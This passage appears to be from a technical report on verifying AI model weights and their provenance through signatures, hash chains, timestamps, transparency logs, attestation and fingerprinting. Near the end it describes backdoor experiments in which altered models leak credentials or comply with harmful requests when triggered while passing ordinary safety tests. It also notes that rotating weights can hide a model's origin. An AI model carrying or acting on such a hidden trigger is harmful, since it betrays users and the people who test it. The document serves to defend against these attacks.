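According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, the attackers probably inserted the backdoor into SolarWinds' product before the final stages of the build, which include signing. The product then went through the company's normal release process. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) identified a backdoored component with a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020. Signed updates containing the backdoor appeared on SolarWinds' website that spring, and the victims included governments and technology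 companies.

According to that account, the attackers did not need to steal a key. An HSM would have signed the altered file, and anyone who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that it came from SolarWinds. Checking the source code before or after the build would have found nothing either, because the original source file was in place at both times.

If identical source code gave identical output, a second build on a machine the attackers didn't control could have caught them, because the two digests would have differed. Developers can check quantization in the same way, but repeating a whole training run is usually far too expensive and may not give the same weights.

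The retailer can use a check that takes less work for S3. Its test team hashes the weights it tested and sends the digest to the approvers without going through the release server. The approvers sign only if the manifest contains the same digest. This would detect a swap of the weights after testing, but not an earlier backdoor that the tests missed.

### Storm-0558: a stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, linked the group to China. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens, which are short signed statements that identify a user to a service.

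Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no system to alert anyone to the age of active keys, so services still accepted the 2016 key in 2023.

The key was also meant to work only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that developers of the mail system assumed a software library would check which accounts a key was valid for. The library checked only that the signature was mathematically correct, so a consumer key gave access to government mailboxes.

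It is still unclear how the hackers got the key. Microsoft first said that a crash in April 2021 had copied the key into a diagnostic file, which ended up on a less protected network where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. In March 2024 it added that it hadn't found any such file containing the key. The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

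If the hackers did copy the key from a diagnostic file or a server's memory, an HSM would probably have stopped them, because the key would never have been there in readable form. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its token-signing keys to HSMs and to isolated parts of Windows, and now rotates the keys automatically. It has also begun moving the services that request signatures into confidential virtual machines, which run inside TEEs. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that this move is about 95% complete for one of the company's two main identity systems. Protecting these services matters because a hacker who controls one can get signatures from an HSM without obtaining the key.

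The two incidents call for almost entirely different safeguards:

| Safeguard | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exportable key in an HSM | No help: the normal release process requested the signature | Would probably have helped, if the hackers copied the key from software |
| Approval by several people | Would have helped only if they compared independent builds | No help once the hackers had a copy of the key |
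| Second build on a separate machine | Would have exposed the altered file | No help |
| Regular key rotation | No help | Services would have rejected the 2016 key in 2023 |
| Checking what each key is valid for | No help | Would have protected government and company mailboxes |
| Register of everything signed | No help: the altered updates would have been in it | Would have exposed tokens that Microsoft never issued |

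The last row is especially useful for snapshots. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Google records as many of its login credentials as it can in a database when it issues them, and checks later requests against that database. A company that signs a few snapshots a day could keep such a register much more easily. Its auditor would then reject any snapshot missing from the register, even one with a valid signature.

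### Old signatures after a key is stolen

Microsoft invalidated the 2016 key on 24 June 2023. Revoking a key that signs access tokens does limited damage, because users can log in again and get new ones. But revoking a key that signs snapshots could cast doubt on years of genuine records and help a developer disown an embarrassing one.

Suppose the retailer discovers on 1 July that a thief has its key, and can show that the key was safe until 1 May. The retailer signed S1, S2 and S3 in March and April. The dates inside those manifests don't prove when it signed them, because the thief can write "2 March" in a forged manifest and sign it in July. S1 is still good evidence if the auditor received it in March, or if a trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed before May. If a manifest dated 20 March first turns up in July without such a timestamp, the auditor should reject it.

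The case is harder if the retailer, like Microsoft, can't say when the theft happened. The thief might already have had the key in March, so even an early date of receipt doesn't prove who made the signature. The auditor then needs other evidence that the retailer issued the snapshot, such as an entry in the HSM's log or the approvers' records.

Those logs must be kept long enough to be useful. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show how its key got out. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to private keys and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years. It suggests ten years or more for some valuable logs. An AI developer that expects audits after ten years should keep its logs longer than that.

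Rotating keys limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the retailer uses a new key each month, with a certificate that states the month it covers. A thief who steals May's key can't forge a snapshot from March, because the verifier will see that the key didn't exist then. At the end of each month, the retailer destroys the private key and keeps the public key so that others can still check the signatures. The Board suggests monthly rotation as an example for cloud login systems, and snapshots could follow the same schedule.

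After a theft, the retailer can also check its archive against independent copies and sign the surviving records with a new key. The new signature shows that the retailer vouched for S1 in July, but it can't replace the missing evidence about March.

### Quantum computers and records kept for decades

A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could quickly work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the matching public key. An HSM offers no protection against this attack, because the attacker needs only the public key, which the auditor must have to check signatures.

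No known machine can forge these signatures yet. If one appears in 2045, its owner could forge a snapshot dated 2026, and the signature would pass verification. Signatures made in 2026 would then stop being evidence unless something else showed that they predated the machine.

Hash functions should resist quantum attacks much better. The best known quantum search for a file that matches a given SHA-256 digest would still take about 2^128 steps. An auditor who has kept the digest of S1 since 2026 could keep using it to recognise the genuine files.

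NIST has two quantum-resistant signature standards for general use. FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, whose security relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, whose security relies only on hash functions. SLH-DSA's assumptions are older and better understood, but its signatures are larger and usually slower to make.

| Algorithm | Signature size | Resists known quantum attacks |
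|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, P-256 | 64 bytes | No |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 256 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 7,856 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA, largest signature | 49,856 bytes | Yes |

These sizes can be a problem for websites, which send signatures with every new connection, but they hardly matter for snapshots. A year of hourly snapshots would need 29 MB for ML-DSA-65 signatures, or 437 MB for the largest SLH-DSA ones, which is far less than the weights take up.

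HSM support is arriving unevenly. The next version of the PKCS#11 interface, 3.2, covers both algorithms. OASIS has announced it as a candidate for full standard status, with a specification dated 14 November 2025. Four organisations, including the HSM makers Entrust and Utimaco, provided statements that they had used it. Futurex's *Post quantum cryptography* lists all three sizes of ML-DSA for the company's own product, but warns that support depends on the software build and tells customers to check their device. An update that adds ML-DSA also changes the firmware, so the FIPS 140-3 certificate for the old version may not cover the new one.

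The signing software also needs to support quantum-resistant keys. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's package accepts only three kinds of HSM key, all elliptic-curve keys that a quantum computer could break. Even if the retailer's HSM supported ML-DSA, the retailer could not use ML-DSA keys through this tool.

If the software allows it, the retailer can sign each manifest with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key, and tell auditors to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. This protects the manifests if a quantum computer breaks the elliptic-curve signature, or if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA, which cryptographers have had much less time to attack.

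## How snapshots are linked and dated

The retailer has three signed manifests, each of which passes verification on its own, but an auditor can't tell whether there was a fourth or whether the retailer really made S2 in March. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an early draft of an internet standard, warns that someone examining such a collection "cannot distinguish an honest archive from a curated one".

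### The chain formula

For each snapshot, the retailer writes a short record and signs it:

```
R_n = ( n, H(M_n), H(R_{n−1}), time, reason )
signature_n = Sign(private key, H(R_n))
```

M_n is the manifest of snapshot n, and H is the hash function. The manifest for S1 had a line for the previous snapshot, and the record now replaces that line. Because the link is outside the manifest, two records can refer to the same manifest, as they will if the retailer rolls back to S1. The link covers the previous record but not its signature, so the retailer can re-sign old records with a new key without breaking the chain.

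Here are the three records, with invented digests:

| n | Manifest | Previous record | Time | Reason | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4e0b... | none | 2 March, 09:00 | Launch | 91af... |
| 2 | c7d3... | 91af... | 16 March, 09:00 | New system prompt | 2b68... |
| 3 | 08e5... | 2b68... | 6 April, 09:00 | Fine-tuned weights | f37c... |

Suppose the prompt in S2 contained a careless line about refunds, and in May an engineer wants to erase it. Deleting the line changes the prompt's digest and therefore the manifest's digest, which no longer matches the c7d3 in record 2. If the engineer changes record 2 to match, its signature fails and its digest no longer matches the 2b68 in record 3. Changing record 3 breaks its signature too, and changes its digest, f37c. Removing record 2 leaves record 3 pointing to a record that no longer exists.

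### Rewriting, truncation and equivocation

An engineer with access to the HSM needs only two new signatures to produce new versions of records 2 and 3 that are consistent with each other. Only an auditor who had kept f37c or a copy of the old records would notice.

Truncation is easier still. After the assistant starts paying out false refunds, the retailer could drop record 3 and claim that S2 ran throughout April. Records 1 and 2 are genuine, and neither contains anything about a successor, because links only point backwards. (A monotonic counter in the hardware, which can only go up, can help here.)

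The retailer could also equivocate by giving the regulator the real record 3 and its insurer a different record 3 in which the weights never changed. Both chains would pass every check, so the regulator and the insurer would find out only if they compared their newest digests.

### What the Merkle Weight Chain's proof requires

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* uses a similar chain for models that keep learning while in service. It calls this the Merkle Weight Chain, though it is a plain chain and not a tree:

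```
h_0 = Hash(W_0)
h_t = Hash( W_t ‖ h_{t−1} ‖ Hash(B_t) )
```

W_t stands for the weights after update t, and B_t for the batch of data used in that update. According to the paper's tamper-evidence proposition, changing any past W_s invalidates h_s and every later value, assuming the hash function is collision-resistant. In a test on a toy model with 24 parameters and ten updates, adding 0.01 to the weights after the third update changed all eight values from h_3 to h_10.

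The last step of the proof requires a validator who already holds the true newest value, h_T. In the toy test, the simulated adversary recomputed the chain from the third update onwards, so the forged chain was internally consistent and only the comparison with the true h_10 exposed it. The paper's logging design gives the validator the newest value by sending each one to an append-only record that the validator controls. The proposition doesn't cover a firm that sends false values from the start.

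The formula has two drawbacks for an audit. It hashes the weights themselves, so anyone recomputing the chain needs a full set of weights for every link, or 140 GB per link for the retailer's model. The retailer's records contain only digests, so an auditor can check the links between them in a fraction of a second. The paper's scheme also sends the time alongside h_t but leaves it out of the hash, so someone could change a date without breaking the chain.

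### Trusted timestamps

The time in the retailer's records comes from the retailer's own clock, and it can set that clock to any date it likes. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the standard way to get a date from somebody else, usually called RFC 3161:

1. The retailer hashes record 3 together with its signature and sends the digest to a timestamp authority, along with a nonce.
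2. The authority checks that the digest has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the digest any further.
3. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key it keeps for this purpose alone, and returns it as a token. The token doesn't name the retailer.

A token may also state how accurate its time is. If two tokens are dated 1.5 seconds apart and each is accurate to within one second, they don't establish which came first, unless the authority has marked its tokens as always in order.

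A token of this kind would protect the retailer's old signatures if a key were stolen. Adams and colleagues describe using such a token to show that a signature was made before its certificate was revoked.

But the authority could lie about the time or lose its key. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had already sought a scheme in which even a dishonest service could not issue a false date. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In their scheme, the service includes details of the previous request in each certificate it signs, and later tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a date can ask that next client for its certificate, which contains a copy of the disputed digest, and then ask the client after that.

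The service can't backdate a document, because other people already hold the certificates that should follow it. It can't postdate one, because it would need details of requests that haven't arrived yet. Haber and Stornetta conclude that the only remaining way to cheat is to prepare a fake chain long enough "to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

Following a chain from client to client is slow, and some clients will have lost their certificates. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) therefore combines many requests into a Merkle tree and proposes printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) calls Surety's hash chain the longest-running one, and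 includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the then-current digest circled in the *New York Times*.

A timestamp can outlast the cryptography behind it if somebody renews it before that cryptography is broken. The 1991 paper suggested stamping the old certificate again with a newer method. The 1992 paper corrected this by requiring the new stamp to cover the document as well as the certificate. Otherwise, anyone who can find collisions for the old hash function can attach the old certificate to a different document. For the retailer, renewal means hashing all 140 GB again with the new function while the old one is still secure. If it has deleted the files by then, it can't renew the evidence that ties them to S1.

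### "Existed before" and "was made at"

A timestamp proves that something existed before a certain time, but not when it was made. The retailer could have finished the weights in S3 in January and had them stamped in April. Haber and Stornetta say that, in general, a timestamp is evidence only that a document has not been backdated.

Even so, stamping is valuable if it is routine. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents as it creates them. By the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. On 6 April the retailer did not know that S3 would go wrong, so it had no reason to lie about it.

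The retailer can prove that a record was made *after* some moment by including a value that nobody could have known earlier. Suppose a public service publishes a new random number every five minutes, and record 3 contains the one from 08:55 on 6 April. If the timestamp token is dated 09:01, somebody completed the record between 08:55 and 09:01.

Without a fresh public number in each record, an operator that planned to tamper with its system in April could sign a month of clean hourly records in March, then have them stamped one by one during April. The number prevents signing in advance, but the operator could still write a false record on the day. The number also dates only the record. To date the weights, the operator would have to use the number in training, for example as the seed that shuffles the data, and an auditor would have to repeat some of the training to check it.

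### Transparency logs

A transparency log collects records from many signers in one Merkle tree and lets outsiders check that its operator never alters or removes an entry. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint with the number of entries and the root of the tree. An inclusion proof like the one in the earlier four-file example shows that record 3 is in the log.

The proof takes up 640 bytes (20 digests) in a log of a million entries and would take up 960 bytes (30 digests) in a log of a billion. With a plain chain, an auditor who held only the newest digest would have to go through all the other records to check the oldest of a million.

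A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie and colleagues give an example in which a log grows from six entries to seven:

```
    six entries              seven entries

     old root                  new root
     /      \                  /      \
    k        i                k        l
  (1–4)    (5–6)            (1–4)     / \
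                                     i   j
                                  (5–6) (7)
```

An auditor who kept the old root asks for a proof and receives k, i and j. The auditor checks that H(k ‖ i) equals the old root, then computes l = H(i ‖ j) and checks that H(k ‖ l) equals the new root. Both roots were computed from the same k and i, so the first six entries have not changed. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests.

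The log's operator can still create a split view by keeping two logs and showing each to different people. Laurie and colleagues admit that their design doesn't prevent this, so users have to trust the log. The usual remedy is independent witnesses. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted, requests a consistency proof whenever it receives a new checkpoint, and adds its own signature only if the proof is correct. According to a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, this cosignature means only that nobody has presented a split view to the witness, so one may still exist.

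Requiring several cosignatures makes equivocation much harder. If a checkpoint needs signatures from N of M witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints must share at least 2N − M signers, and an honest witness never signs both. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 8, one corrupt witness could be enough to allow equivocation. With a quorum of 11, it would take seven, but the log would stall whenever five witnesses were offline.

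These figures assume that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses in the hands of custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. Counting witnesses by organisation would be safer than counting them by device. The same post stresses that witnesses don't inspect the entries' contents, so they would cosign even a log full of false snapshots.

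A log shows the order of its entries more reliably than their dates. For instance, entries in version 2 of Sigstore's public log carry no signed time, so the signer also needs an RFC 3161 timestamp token, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

### Keeping the log private

Few AI companies will want to put every snapshot in a public log. Mih's draft lets the company keep the log on its own servers and send only checkpoints to outside witnesses. Each checkpoint contains the log's current size and commitment (a digest or set of digests covering all the entries), along with the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The witness compares the previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, it must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone changed the log.

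A company that publishes checkpoints must also declare the longest interval it will leave between them, so that a missing checkpoint is a warning. This handles truncation better than the logging rule in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, which creates an entry only when the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs have drifted far enough. In the paper's simulation of 500 updates, a fast-changing model generated 128 entries, a slow one 29 and a frozen one none. The rule saves a lot of storage, but a validator who receives nothing can't easily tell whether the model is frozen or the company has stopped reporting. The paper suggests treating unusually long gaps as suspicious.

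If the retailer sends a checkpoint every hour and the witness takes five minutes to sign it, the retailer has at most 65 minutes to backdate an entry, because anything newer than the last witnessed checkpoint has no outside protection. A witness also can't detect a second log that the retailer has never mentioned. To rule that out, the servers would have to refuse to run any snapshot that isn't in the witnessed log.

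### When a distributed ledger helps

A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, includes blockchains among the defences against equivocating logs. A blockchain is a chain of records that many computers maintain jointly, following rules that let them agree on the next entry without trusting one another. Cryptocurrencies need this agreement because two people may try to spend the same coin. Only the retailer writes to its own chain, so it has no competing entries to settle. It just needs its newest digest kept where the retailer can't change it, and a few witnesses can do that more cheaply than a blockchain.

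A distributed ledger is worth using when the parties can't agree on a log operator or set of witnesses, as might happen between rival governments, or when they fear that an operator will refuse their entries. A company can also post a single digest to an existing public blockchain every day, much as Surety prints one in a newspaper. In either case, the ledger is no better than a log at detecting a false record.

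### Fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies

So far each snapshot has had one predecessor, but models branch. Suppose the retailer also fine-tunes the original weights on French text and averages the result with S3's weights. Suppose it separately makes a 4-bit copy of S3's weights for its shop tills.

| Weights | Parents | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | Original model |
| B | A | Fine-tuned on customer conversations (used in S3) |
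| C | A | Fine-tuned on French text |
| D | B | Quantized to 4 bits |
| E | B and C | Averaged in equal shares |

A record therefore needs a list of parents, each identified by its digest. The records form a graph with no loops, because a record has to exist before another can include its digest. When B turns out to be faulty, the retailer can see that D and E may have inherited the fault and that C has not. A list ordered by date would have put C between B and D without showing which snapshots came from which.

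The graph exposes missing records less reliably than a line does. An auditor who holds the digest of E's record can verify B, C and A by following the links back, but won't learn that D existed, because nothing in E's ancestry refers to it. The retailer should therefore enter every record from every branch in one numbered log. The log fixes the order of the records and makes deletions visible, and each record's list of parents shows its ancestry.

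A signed list of parents is only the retailer's claim. An auditor who has the files can usually check D and E by repeating the quantization and the averaging, but checking B and C requires evidence of how the weights were made.

### What a published digest reveals

Nobody can reconstruct 140 GB of weights from their digest, or learn from it how capable the model is or what data it was trained on. But anyone who already has a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the digests. If a company publishes the digest of its weights and is secretly using a free model it downloaded, anyone else who has downloaded that model can find out. Someone who obtains leaked weights can check that they are genuine in the same way. Equal digests also show that the model hasn't changed between snapshots, as with S1 and S2.

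A long list of digests reveals more than a single digest. If the retailer published the digests of all 140 of its 1 GB pieces, competitors would know the model's size and could see how many pieces changed with each update.

The retailer can avoid most of this by adding a random value, like the one that protects a short configuration file from guessing. It publishes H(r ‖ H(R_n)), where r is 32 secret random bytes, new for each record. Outsiders then have nothing to compare the published value with. The retailer must keep r as carefully as the record itself and later give it to the auditor, because without r it can't prove which record it published.

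Random values don't hide how often the company publishes. Mih notes that a log checkpoint reveals the log's size and how often the company issues checkpoints, and suggests padding the log with dummy entries where the count is sensitive. A developer that logged each training checkpoint as it was made would show competitors when a large training run began and ended. It could hide this by adding the same number of entries every hour, whether or not anything was training.

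## What provenance records say about a model's origin and behaviour

The retailer's log now shows which weights S3 contained and by what date they existed. It also lists a reason, "Fine-tuned weights", but that is only the retailer's claim. The weights might have been fine-tuned from some other model, or on conversations that a fraudster had tampered with. To find out why S3 pays refunds to people who never placed an order, an auditor needs evidence of how the weights were produced, which a signature on the finished files doesn't provide.

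### A provenance statement for S3

Software companies already have a format for this kind of evidence. In in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, a statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its digest, and a predicate, which contains claims about that file. Whoever makes the claims signs the two together. The predicate might be a test report, a list of parts or an account of how someone built the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines a standard predicate for accounts of a build. Here is a simplified one for the fine-tune that produced S3, with invented digests:

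```
subject         S3 weights, 140 files              5da3...
predicate type  SLSA build provenance
  build type    full fine-tune
  parameters    2 passes over the data, seed 4417
  inputs        S1 weights                         7c1e...
                customer conversations             6b1f...
                training script                    90ae...
                software image                     b7d5...
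  builder       Example Cloud training service
  finished      2026-04-04 09:20 UTC
signed by       Example Cloud's build key
```

The auditor can match 7c1e to the weights line in S1's manifest and 5da3 to the same line in S3's. The signer is the cloud company that trained the model, and it has less reason than the retailer to hide a mistake in the data.

A verifier can also check a series of statements against a policy. According to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), in-toto can confirm that only the expected parties carried out each step, and in the right order. If the retailer's policy requires someone to remove customers' names before training, S3 fails the check unless a signed statement covers that step.

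SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to fake the record:

| Build level | Requirement | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The build process produces a provenance record | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces the record and signs it | Changes to the record or the file after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building | Tampering during the build |

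At every level, the verifier has to trust the build service. A provenance record from SolarWinds' compromised build server could have listed the original source file and carried a valid signature.

### How Atlas attests each stage

Atlas moves some of this trust from the company that runs the machines to the processors inside them. A program called the attestation client runs alongside each of four stages in a model's life: data processing, training, evaluation and deployment.

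1. The client hashes every input, such as a dataset or a set of base weights, and has a verification service check it against known good digests and earlier records.
2. The stage runs inside a TEE. The hardware measures the firmware and software that the machine has loaded.
3. The client records what happens to the inputs, including changes to the data, the training settings and the weights.
4. When the stage ends, the client hashes the outputs and signs a record of everything it has measured, using a key generated inside the TEE.
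5. The new record includes the digest of the record behind each verified input. The client sends it to a transparency log.

For S3, the training record would include the digest of the record from the data-cleaning stage. If someone swapped the conversations between the two stages, the digest of the cleaning stage's output would not match that of the training stage's input. An auditor can start at deployment and follow the links back as far as necessary.

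Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, built a prototype with Intel's TDX technology, their extended version of Sigstore's public log, and a record format first used for photographs and news. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results by relevance. Training with the prototype took less than 8% longer, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Caching cut verification time by up to half.

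Spoczynski and colleagues call these performance tests preliminary, and the results may have little bearing on a model like the retailer's. The versions of the ranking model were based on 2-billion-parameter models, 1/35 the size of the retailer's, and ran on ordinary Intel processors. Large models train on many GPUs at once. The prototype protects data moving between processor and GPU, but attesting the GPUs themselves was still difficult, and support for distributed training was left to future work.

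A developer could also get around the system by training a model in secret and then bringing it in as "base weights". Every later record would be accurate, but the secret training would not appear in any of them. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that comprehensive tracking exposes undeclared inputs, but it can expose only those that pass through the attested system. A verifier could reject any base model without its own provenance record, but that would exclude most of the models that people can download today.

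### AICert, AIBoMGen and bills of materials

AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, uses a TPM to certify which code and data went into a training run, so the auditor also has to check the software that reports the digests of that code and data. AIBoMGen, a research prototype, relies on a neutral training platform to record each job's data, settings and software and sign the result, so the auditor has to trust whoever runs the platform.

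AIBoMGen's record is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the software security organisation OWASP, can both describe models and datasets. A bill of materials for S3 would list the base model and its licence, the conversations, and the software packages.

These lists are most useful when somebody discovers a flaw. If the base model had one, a company with hundreds of AI products could search its bills of materials for 7c1e and find every product that contains it. But a bill of materials doesn't have to be signed, and a signer can leave out a component.

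### Measured claims and asserted claims

Even a statement signed inside a TEE mixes facts that the machine measured with claims that a person typed in.

| Claim about S3 | What the machine can measure | What someone has to assert |
|---|---|---|
| Training started from S1's weights | The digest of the files it read | Where S1's weights came from |
| The data were customer conversations | The digest of the data | That real customers wrote them and nobody planted any |
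| The training script ran as described | The script, settings and software it loaded | That GPUs outside the TEE returned correct results |
| Training ended on 4 April | Only its own clock | The date, unless a timestamp authority confirms it |
| The model passed its refund tests | The tests it ran and their results | That the tests covered the right things |

The cause of S3's fault could easily lie in the last column. If fraudsters had planted 300 fake conversations in which staff refund strangers, the digest of the data would cover those along with the genuine ones. An auditor would have to read the conversations to find them. (Repeating part of the training can check whether this data really produced these weights, but it would reproduce the fault too.)

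### Fingerprints for models without records

Few public models come with records like these. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million. A model whose page says it was trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. Investigators can look for evidence of a model's origin in its weights. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents one tool for this, cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a base model's weights.

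Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, makes this visible. Take a base model with just two weights, (3, 4), and a fine-tuned copy with (3.1, 3.9). The similarity is

```
(3 × 3.1 + 4 × 3.9) / (5.00 × 4.98) = 0.9996
```

where 5.00 and 4.98 are the lengths of the two lists. An unrelated model with weights (4, −3) scores 0. With only two weights, a high score could be luck, but two random lists of a million numbers typically score within about 0.001 of zero.

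Cisco's Model Provenance Kit (2026) compares two models in two stages. The first stage checks their configurations without loading any weights and, according to Help Net Security, treats pairs with identical architecture specifications as related. This shortcut is risky because, as the same article warns, many independent models share an architecture.

If the configurations are inconclusive, the kit loads the weights and combines five signals into a score from 0 to 1. Two signals compare how the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) are positioned relative to one another and how their sizes are distributed. A third compares the small layers that keep numbers in a workable range, and a fourth compares how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last. The fifth compares weight values directly, as in the example above. The kit leaves tokenizers out of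 the score because independent developers often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, with a match threshold of 0.70. It reported 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall. These figures correspond to finding 52 related pairs, missing three and wrongly matching one unrelated pair. The kit identified every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy. Its errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

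Cisco's database contains about 150 base models. At a rate of one false match in 56, checking a model that descends from none of them against them all would produce two or three false matches. The real rate may be lower, because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs in its test.

Help Net Security reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese startup. Customers who can only use a model over the internet can't check its origin by fingerprinting, because the kit needs downloadable weights. They could have learned about Kimi 2.5 directly from a signed statement that listed its digest among the inputs.

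### Resemblance and descent

People also disagree about what counts as descent. Cisco found that one reviewer could call two models related while another called them independent, both with good reasons. Its Model Provenance Constitution therefore limits provenance to cases where one model's weights derive from another's. Fine-tuning, merging and formal distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) count, but training on text generated by another model doesn't, by itself.

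In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fingerprints agree with documented descent. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which start from the weights of Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. For each Nemotron model, they measured what share of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used Cisco's kit to compare weights and another company's method to compare outputs.

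| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, by weights | Qwen share, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, though the outputs of the models built on NVIDIA's own weights also resembled Qwen's more than chance would suggest. There were only ten of these models, so the resemblance may mean little. But NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make the outputs similar without any shared weights.

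Chang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint as a reason to suspect descent. Cisco's rules for establishing descent require documents that name the parent model and the method, a check of the actual checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis.

Someone can hide a model's origin by rotating its weights in a way that doesn't change what the model computes. A direct comparison will then miss the match, although other mathematical properties of the weights survive. Weight comparison also cannot detect distillation, according to *modelDNA*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these methods as informative in many cases, although people can circumvent them.

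### From "verified" to "safe to run"

Suppose all the evidence is good, and the retailer concludes that because it has verified S3's provenance, S3 is safe to run. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. These are the files that the publisher signed.
2. The record of how the publisher made them is true and complete.
3. The base model, the data and the training code contained nothing harmful.
4. Training on harmless inputs produces a model that behaves well.
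5. A model that behaves well in general will behave well in this job, with these instructions and tools.
6. Therefore, the model is safe to run.

A signature supports the claim about the files, and attested records support much of the claim about the process, but the rest of the argument needs other evidence.

Harmless inputs can also produce a harmful model. If the retailer's staff used to refund angry customers as a goodwill gesture, the model might learn to refund anyone who complains, including people who never ordered anything. There would be no attacker, and every provenance record would be accurate. The same weights would pose little danger in an assistant that couldn't issue refunds. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) concludes that attribution "is not a certificate of benign behavior".

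### Two backdoor experiments

The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The company needed only a public dataset and a rented GPU. The researchers then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, where it disclosed the project's credentials when it encountered the trigger. They believe almost none of the security tools companies use today would detect this.

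In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a backdoor stays hidden. Some recent models keep part of what they have learned in large lookup tables. The input determines which entries the model retrieves, and a gate controls how much they affect the answer. The team altered only this memory system.

The first attack was on a model with 14.2 million parameters that had to choose one of five tools. The model picked the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. Closing the memory gates cut the attack's success rate to 0.32%, so the backdoor did work through the memory.

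The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. The team changed 32.8 million of them, or 0.019%, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from two standard test sets. They trained a separate altered copy for each set.

| | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
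| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request and the original with two, so an ordinary safety test would have rated the altered model at least as safe as the original. One of the altered copies also answered 84 out of 100 factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a gap too small to raise much suspicion.

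### Before and after signing

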